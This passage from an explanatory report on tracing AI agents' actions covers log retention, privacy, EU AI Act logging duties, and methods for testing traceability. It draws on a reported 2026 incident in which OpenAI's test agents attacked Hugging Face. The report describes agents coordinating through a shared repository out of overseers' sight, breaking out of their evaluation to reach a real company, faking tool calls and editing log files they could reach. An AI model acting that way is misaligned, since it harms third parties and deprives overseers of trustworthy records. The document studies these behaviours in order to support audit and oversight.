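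### The shortest period limits the whole trace

Suppose the shop leaves every setting at its default and keeps its session records for 30 days. The role changed on 14 September, so the records would expire as follows:

- 14 October: the record of `sess-71`, including Ines's prompt.
- 13 December: run 9034 and the cloud entry in CloudTrail's event history.
- 13 March 2027: GitHub's audit log entry for the opening of pull request 482.

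If someone notices the wider access on 1 November, the investigator can trace it from the cloud entry to the run, the commit and the trailer. The trailer gives the session ID, `sess-71`, but the record of that session is gone. Even if the shop paid to keep its cloud logs for ten years, it could find the instruction for only 30 days.

A missing record in the middle of the trail is less serious if the investigator can reach the earlier records another way. In January, the cloud entry and the run would be gone, but `git blame` on the role's file would still identify commit `c4e1` and its trailer. The investigator could then show who had proposed the change, but not when the pipeline applied it.

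The prompt needs the longest retention because it comes first. If a pull request waits 40 days for approval, a 30-day session record is gone before the change even takes effect. The shop can work out the period it needs:

retention for session records = time allowed for noticing a problem + longest delay between prompt and effect

Pull requests can wait up to 40 days, so the shop has to keep session records for 220 days to trace a change for 180 days after it takes effect. If investigations take weeks, it needs to keep the records longer or pause deletion as soon as an investigation starts.

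### The conflict with privacy

Keeping every prompt for 220 days creates a sensitive archive. An engineer might paste a customer's complaint into a prompt, or ask the agent to help with a letter about her own health. Tool results can contain whole customer records. Outside services that all receive the same trace identifier can also use it to link one person's activities.

One remedy is to put only hashes in the protected log and keep the content elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this for any record that goes to a public transparency log. The investigator can later check that the stored prompt matches its hash, and the shop can delete the prompt without breaking the chain. Similarly, *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content after the retention period but keeps the entry, its hash and the decision.

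A plain hash can reveal short or predictable content. Someone who suspects that an entry contains Ines's email address can hash the address and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, provided the shop stores the value with the content and deletes both together. Even then, an entry in a public log reveals that something happened at that time. Once the shop has deleted the prompt, the hash can't restore it, so the trace shows only that Ines typed something at 09:12.

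Using a different identifier for each service reduces the risk of linking. The shop could send one value to Google and another to Salesforce, and keep a private table that connects both to `sess-71`. The two vendors could no longer match their records by that value, though they could still match them by Ines's email address if the shop sent it. However, every trace would then depend on the table, so it needs the same protection as the session records and must be kept at least as long.

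If a record is encrypted to the auditor, only the auditor's key can open it. This suits content that the shop must preserve but its own staff shouldn't read. However, it slows down urgent investigations, and losing the key makes the record permanently unreadable. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But the recorder derives those keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. Deleting an event's own key doesn't erase the event either, because the key can be derived again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that erasing keys satisfies European data protection law, since that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

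Restricting access is the simplest remedy, and most teams should start with it. The shop can limit the session records to a few investigators, require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and log each time someone opens a record. These limits don't protect the records from a court order or a stolen administrator account, so they work best with encrypted storage and a firm deletion date.

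The shop could sensibly keep full prompts in a restricted, encrypted store for 220 days, keep hashes in a separate chain, and use one trace identifier inside the company and different identifiers outside it. Encrypting records to an outside auditor seems worthwhile only if the shop expects a dispute in which its own staff are suspects. Redacting prompts before storing them is risky. The recorder that Zorz describes finds secrets and personal data by matching common patterns, so it can miss unusual ones, and redaction can also remove words an investigator needs.

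### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A coding agent that repairs a returns report wouldn't normally count as high-risk. If the shop adapted the agent to rank job applicants, the agent would probably qualify, and the shop could take on the duties of a provider.

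| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control on the same terms |

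Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. For most systems, Article 12 requires logs that help people do things such as identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it doesn't list the exact fields to record. It doesn't explicitly require a log of every prompt or an identifier shared with other systems. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it also doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence. A system could therefore meet the logging duty even if an investigator can't trace a database entry back to a prompt.

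The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

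A company that falls under the Act shouldn't rely on its suppliers' default settings to meet the six-month minimum. Ninety days is about half of that, and even GitHub's 180 days is at least a day short.

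## Testing whether actions can be traced, and what real investigations show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, because credentials, a storage account and a hostname turned up in both companies' investigations. A later investigation of the same incident came close to measuring how often an agent's actions can be traced.

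### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had caused them, but not which model the system used.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, it found out as follows:

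1. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls. The calls involved roles belonging to an internal package repository, a server from which agents download software.
2. Investigators connected the alert to runs of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.
3. A file from an earlier run led them to one user's account on another company's storage platform, where the agents had been keeping files.
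4. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face.
5. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package repository had also turned up in its own investigation.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

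The credentials, the account and the hostname are all distinctive, so together they are strong evidence of which company was involved, but they don't link an entry in Hugging Face's log to a particular agent session, let alone a prompt. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads had also shared one credential for the package repository, so a login there couldn't show which agent was acting. The shop has the same problem with `svc_reports`.

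OpenAI had traced some of the agents' earlier activity correctly, but this didn't prevent the attack. On 27 June, its monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the research environment, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

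Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. According to its account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it recovered the agent's logs from a code sandbox the agent had used and matched them with its own platform logs. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. An investigator who plans to use a model for this work should check beforehand that it will accept such material.

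The delays in other 2026 incidents can't be compared directly, because one ends with a report, one with a discovery and one with containment. The Australian government received a report on 10 September about access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier. Anthropic found in July that evaluations since April had reached real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute contained its own incident within an hour. None of these delays measures how long it takes to trace a log entry to an agent session.

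### Tracing messages to individual agents

After OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, investigators still had to work out which agents had done what. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package repository, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators had a copy of the messages and the session records of about 1,300 agent runs.

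To estimate how much of the activity these records covered, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the tool call that wrote each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(These are the figures in the report's text. Its more detailed breakdown adds up to 101.)

Some traces failed because the session record ended before the agent wrote the message. Others failed because the agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, had reset and lost part of the record. One message came from a background script hours after the last entry in the agent's record.

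An earlier version of this test found a much bigger gap. The investigators first worked from about 285 session records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. Anyone who read only those records would have seen plenty of relevant activity and no sign that most of it was missing. But when the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then traced 25% of a larger sample of about 300. It later supplied a broader set of records, which made the 93% result possible.

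The session records also lacked a time for each action. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running `date`. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was also weighted towards parts of the records with many known times. At the shop, where unrelated sessions send six calls a second, even a margin of 12 seconds either side would include 144 unrelated calls, so the harness should record the time of every tool call.

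More than 7% of the session records contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the session records, because a separate mechanism had made them. This is good evidence for keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach.

The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

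### Five dimensions and their metrics

The message test measured whether an investigator could get from an action to an agent. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of what they call auditability, with two metrics for each. The examples below use invented numbers for the shop:

| Dimension | Metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability: what happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with any record | 18 of 20 actions have an entry: 90% |
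| | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive in recorded actions | One entry has all four fields, another has two: 75% |
| Lifecycle coverage: in what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of a task's stages on record | Four of five stages are on record, but the wait for approval isn't: 80% |
| | Gap burden: total size of the missing stages | The wait lasted from 09:20 to 11:40: 140 minutes |
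| Policy checkability: did it follow the rules? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the records can settle | They settle 7 of 10 rules: 70% |
| | Audit detection latency: time until the records can reveal a violation | A change at 11:46 appears in the log at 11:51: 5 minutes |
| Responsibility attribution: who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | 150 of 200 actions: 75% |
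| | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | One chain has four links, another has two: 3 |
| Evidence integrity: can anyone trust the record? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 to 3 | A hash-chained log: 2 |
| | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record | 40 seconds |

A single metric can mislead. If the shop logs the name of every tool the agent calls but none of the arguments or results, its action coverage is 100% but its record fidelity is close to zero. By convention, coverage is also 100% when an agent performs no relevant actions, so a score is of little use without the number of actions it is based on.

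Under the formal definition, audit detection latency ends when the records make it possible to detect the violation, even if nobody looks at them. The latency in the table is still five minutes if the shop doesn't notice the wider access until November, so the shop should measure the time to notice separately.

Attribution chain depth counts back from whatever carried out the action and stops at the first gap. If the records for the customer query include Ines's name but don't show which agent acted for her, her name doesn't count. A complete chain ends with the person who started the task, so the shop needs a separate score for whether it can find the prompt.

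To count as auditable in this framework, a system has to meet a minimum standard on every metric except audit detection latency, attribution chain depth and verification cost, which leaves seven of the ten. Nian and colleagues don't say what the minimums should be, and they haven't measured all five dimensions on one deployed system. Their evidence about existing projects is indirect. An automated scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, which they treat as a sign that the projects would also be hard to audit.

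Several of these metrics are also hard to calculate in practice. For example, to calculate the share of actions on record, the shop needs the total number of actions, including unrecorded ones, and it can't get that total from the agent's own records.

### Why one missing field can make a rule impossible to check

Suppose the shop has a rule that nobody may approve a change they asked for themselves. Tomas approved pull request 482, and the agent opened it under its own identity. The shop has the commit, the approval and the deployment, but no record of who gave the agent the task. Two histories fit these records:

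- Ines gave the agent the task and Tomas approved the result, which follows the rule.
- Tomas gave the agent the task and then approved the result himself, which breaks it.

Both leave exactly the same entries, so the shop can't determine from them which one happened. It could if the entries had one more field, the name of the person who gave the task.

This is an example of the undecidability result by Nian and colleagues from the first section. Formally, a rule needs a set of fields F, and an auditor can check the rule only if the records left by all the relevant steps together contain every field in F. The shop therefore needs the requester's name in only one reliable record, provided the investigator can connect that record to the approval.

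The formal condition is a little too strict. If complete records show that nobody approved the change, the change broke the shop's approval requirement even if the requester's name is missing. As a more practical test, an assessor can take each important rule and try to describe two histories with identical records, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. If she succeeds, the shop needs to record another field.

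This framework covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer requires judging the content, so even a complete set of fields may not be enough to determine whether the agent broke it.

### A test the shop can run

The shop can measure its own tracing like this:

1. List the systems that its agents can reach, and collect those systems' own log entries for a fixed period. The period should go back as far as the shop claims it can trace.
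2. Draw a random sample of entries.
3. Remove an entry only if there is good evidence that a person, a dashboard or a scheduled job caused it. Entries of unknown origin stay in.
4. Give each remaining entry to an investigator who didn't build the trail and has only the access she would have in a real case.
5. Ask her to identify the agent, the session, the person and the prompt, and to save the evidence for each link. Time her, and stop after an hour.
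6. Record why each failed trace failed.

The sample has to come from the affected systems, not from the session records. Suppose Tomas's laptop has telemetry turned off. A test that starts from recorded sessions can never select one of his, so the shop could trace every session in the sample and report a 100% success rate. His agent's queries still appear in the database log, so a sample from that log can include them. Wijk and colleagues found their missing records the same way, by starting from messages.

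Keeping entries of unknown origin makes the result conservative, since some of them may have nothing to do with agents. Removing them would be worse, because the test would then miss agents' untraceable actions.

If the shop reports the investigator's median time for successful traces only, it leaves out the cases that took longest. It's better to report how long it took to trace half of all the entries, counting failures as longer than an hour.

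### What 150 out of 200 shows

Suppose 200 entries remain after step 3, and the investigator traces 150 of them to a prompt. The success rate is 75%, but another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 200, this becomes

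(0.7596 ± 0.0608) / 1.0192

or about 69% to 80%. The shop could reasonably say that it can trace about three-quarters of these events, but it couldn't claim 85%. To narrow the range to about three percentage points either side, it would need around 800 entries.

The same formula gives an interval of about 86% to 97% for the METR figure of 93 successes out of 100. The investigators also conclude that the agents in their records were responsible for "well over 95%" of the message activity. They found the agent for 99 of the 100 messages, which gives an interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. Their conclusion may be right, but it is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports.

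The overall rate can also hide large differences between systems:

| Type of event | Traced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 30 of 32 | 94% | 80–98% |
| Cloud changes | 24 of 28 | 86% | 69–94% |
| Database queries | 76 of 112 | 68% | 59–76% |
| Actions in SaaS applications | 20 of 28 | 71% | 53–85% |

More than half the sampled entries are database queries. If agents made more code changes next month, the overall rate could rise even if the shop improved nothing. Cloud changes may matter most, but 28 entries are too few for a precise estimate. The shop can sample more of them, as long as it weights each type by its real share when calculating the overall rate.

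The formula assumes the entries are independent, but they often aren't. If 30 of the 50 failures come from one laptop, the sample holds less information than 200 separate cases would, so the interval is too narrow.

The reasons for the 50 failures are more useful than the rate when deciding what to fix:

| Where the trace stopped | Failures | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry had no usable identifier | 21 | Add a query comment, tag or session name |
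| The session record was missing or had expired | 12 | Turn on telemetry, or keep records longer |
| A system in between dropped the identifier | 9 | Repair that handoff |
| Several sessions fitted equally well | 5 | Record more precise times and a unique identifier |
| The investigator couldn't get access in time | 3 | Arrange emergency access |

Fixing the missing identifiers would raise the rate to at most 171 out of 200, or 85.5%. Some of those traces may have a second break further along, which the shop can't see until it repairs the first.

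### Planted actions and wrong links

A trace that ends at the wrong session looks like a success in this test, because nobody knows the true origin of the actions in ordinary log entries. The shop therefore needs some actions whose origin it already knows.

Someone outside the investigation team can have agents perform harmless actions, such as reading a test record or changing a label on an unused cloud resource. That person keeps a sealed list of the session and prompt behind each action, and mixes their log entries into the sample. The security team's manager should know about the exercise, so that a planted action doesn't set off a real emergency response.

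The planted actions should include cases that are easy to get wrong:

- Two sessions run the same query within a second of each other.
- A sub-agent acts on an instruction from its parent.
- A queued job runs after the session has ended.
- A person performs the action by hand, using an account that an agent also uses.
- A request carries a trace identifier copied from another session.

The action done by hand shows whether investigators blame agents for things people did, and the copied identifier shows whether they check a link before accepting it.

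Suppose the shop plants 60 actions. The investigator traces 48 to the right origin and three to the wrong one, and fails to trace nine. The error rate among her 51 completed traces is 5.9%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. If the ordinary traces have the same error rate, about nine of the 150 counted as successes are wrong, and the share of events that the shop traces correctly is closer to 71% than 75%. The real error rate may be lower, since the planted cases are deliberately difficult.

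Even if the investigator completed 60 traces without a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

The same exercise can test tracing software. An AI agent may reconstruct hundreds of links in the time a person takes to check one, and the METR investigators found it hard to spot their agents' errors. The shop could measure the agent's error rate by comparing its answers with the sealed list. It should repeat the test whenever it changes its harness, MCP server or pipeline, because any of these changes can break a link.

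### What an assessor should ask to see

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a set of six questions that the makers of an agent system should answer publicly. Five match the dimensions, and the sixth asks what happens when logs are missing. An assessor can use the same questions to request demonstrations:

| Question on the card | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | An entry of her choice, with the arguments and the result |
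| Which stages of a task does it cover? | A task that included a refusal, a retry and an approval |
| Which policies can software check? | The check run on one known violation and one action that followed the rule |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | A sub-agent's action traced back to a person and a prompt |
| What protects the record from changes? | An altered copy of the log, and the check that detects it |
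| What happens when logs are missing? | The same trace with the session record withheld |

A useful card lists the system's weaknesses. In the sample card for Aegis, the firewall for tool calls, Nian and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't cover delegation chains and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. An assessor can plan around these gaps, whereas a claim of "full traceability" with no sample to support it gives her nothing to check.

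She should also ask for the results of the shop's latest test, including how the shop chose the sample, which entries it removed and why, the reason for each failure, and the number of wrong links among the planted actions. A success rate without these details could come from a sample of recorded sessions or from a test that nobody could fail.

She should then pick some log entries herself and watch someone trace them. This can quickly expose a trail that doesn't work, but it can't replace the larger test. If she picks ten entries and the shop traces them all, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all entries it can trace runs from 72% to 100%.

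Finally, she should ask for the file from the last real investigation, and check who received the finding and what they did with it. OpenAI's responders linked the June activity to the right evaluation, and the run was allowed to continue.
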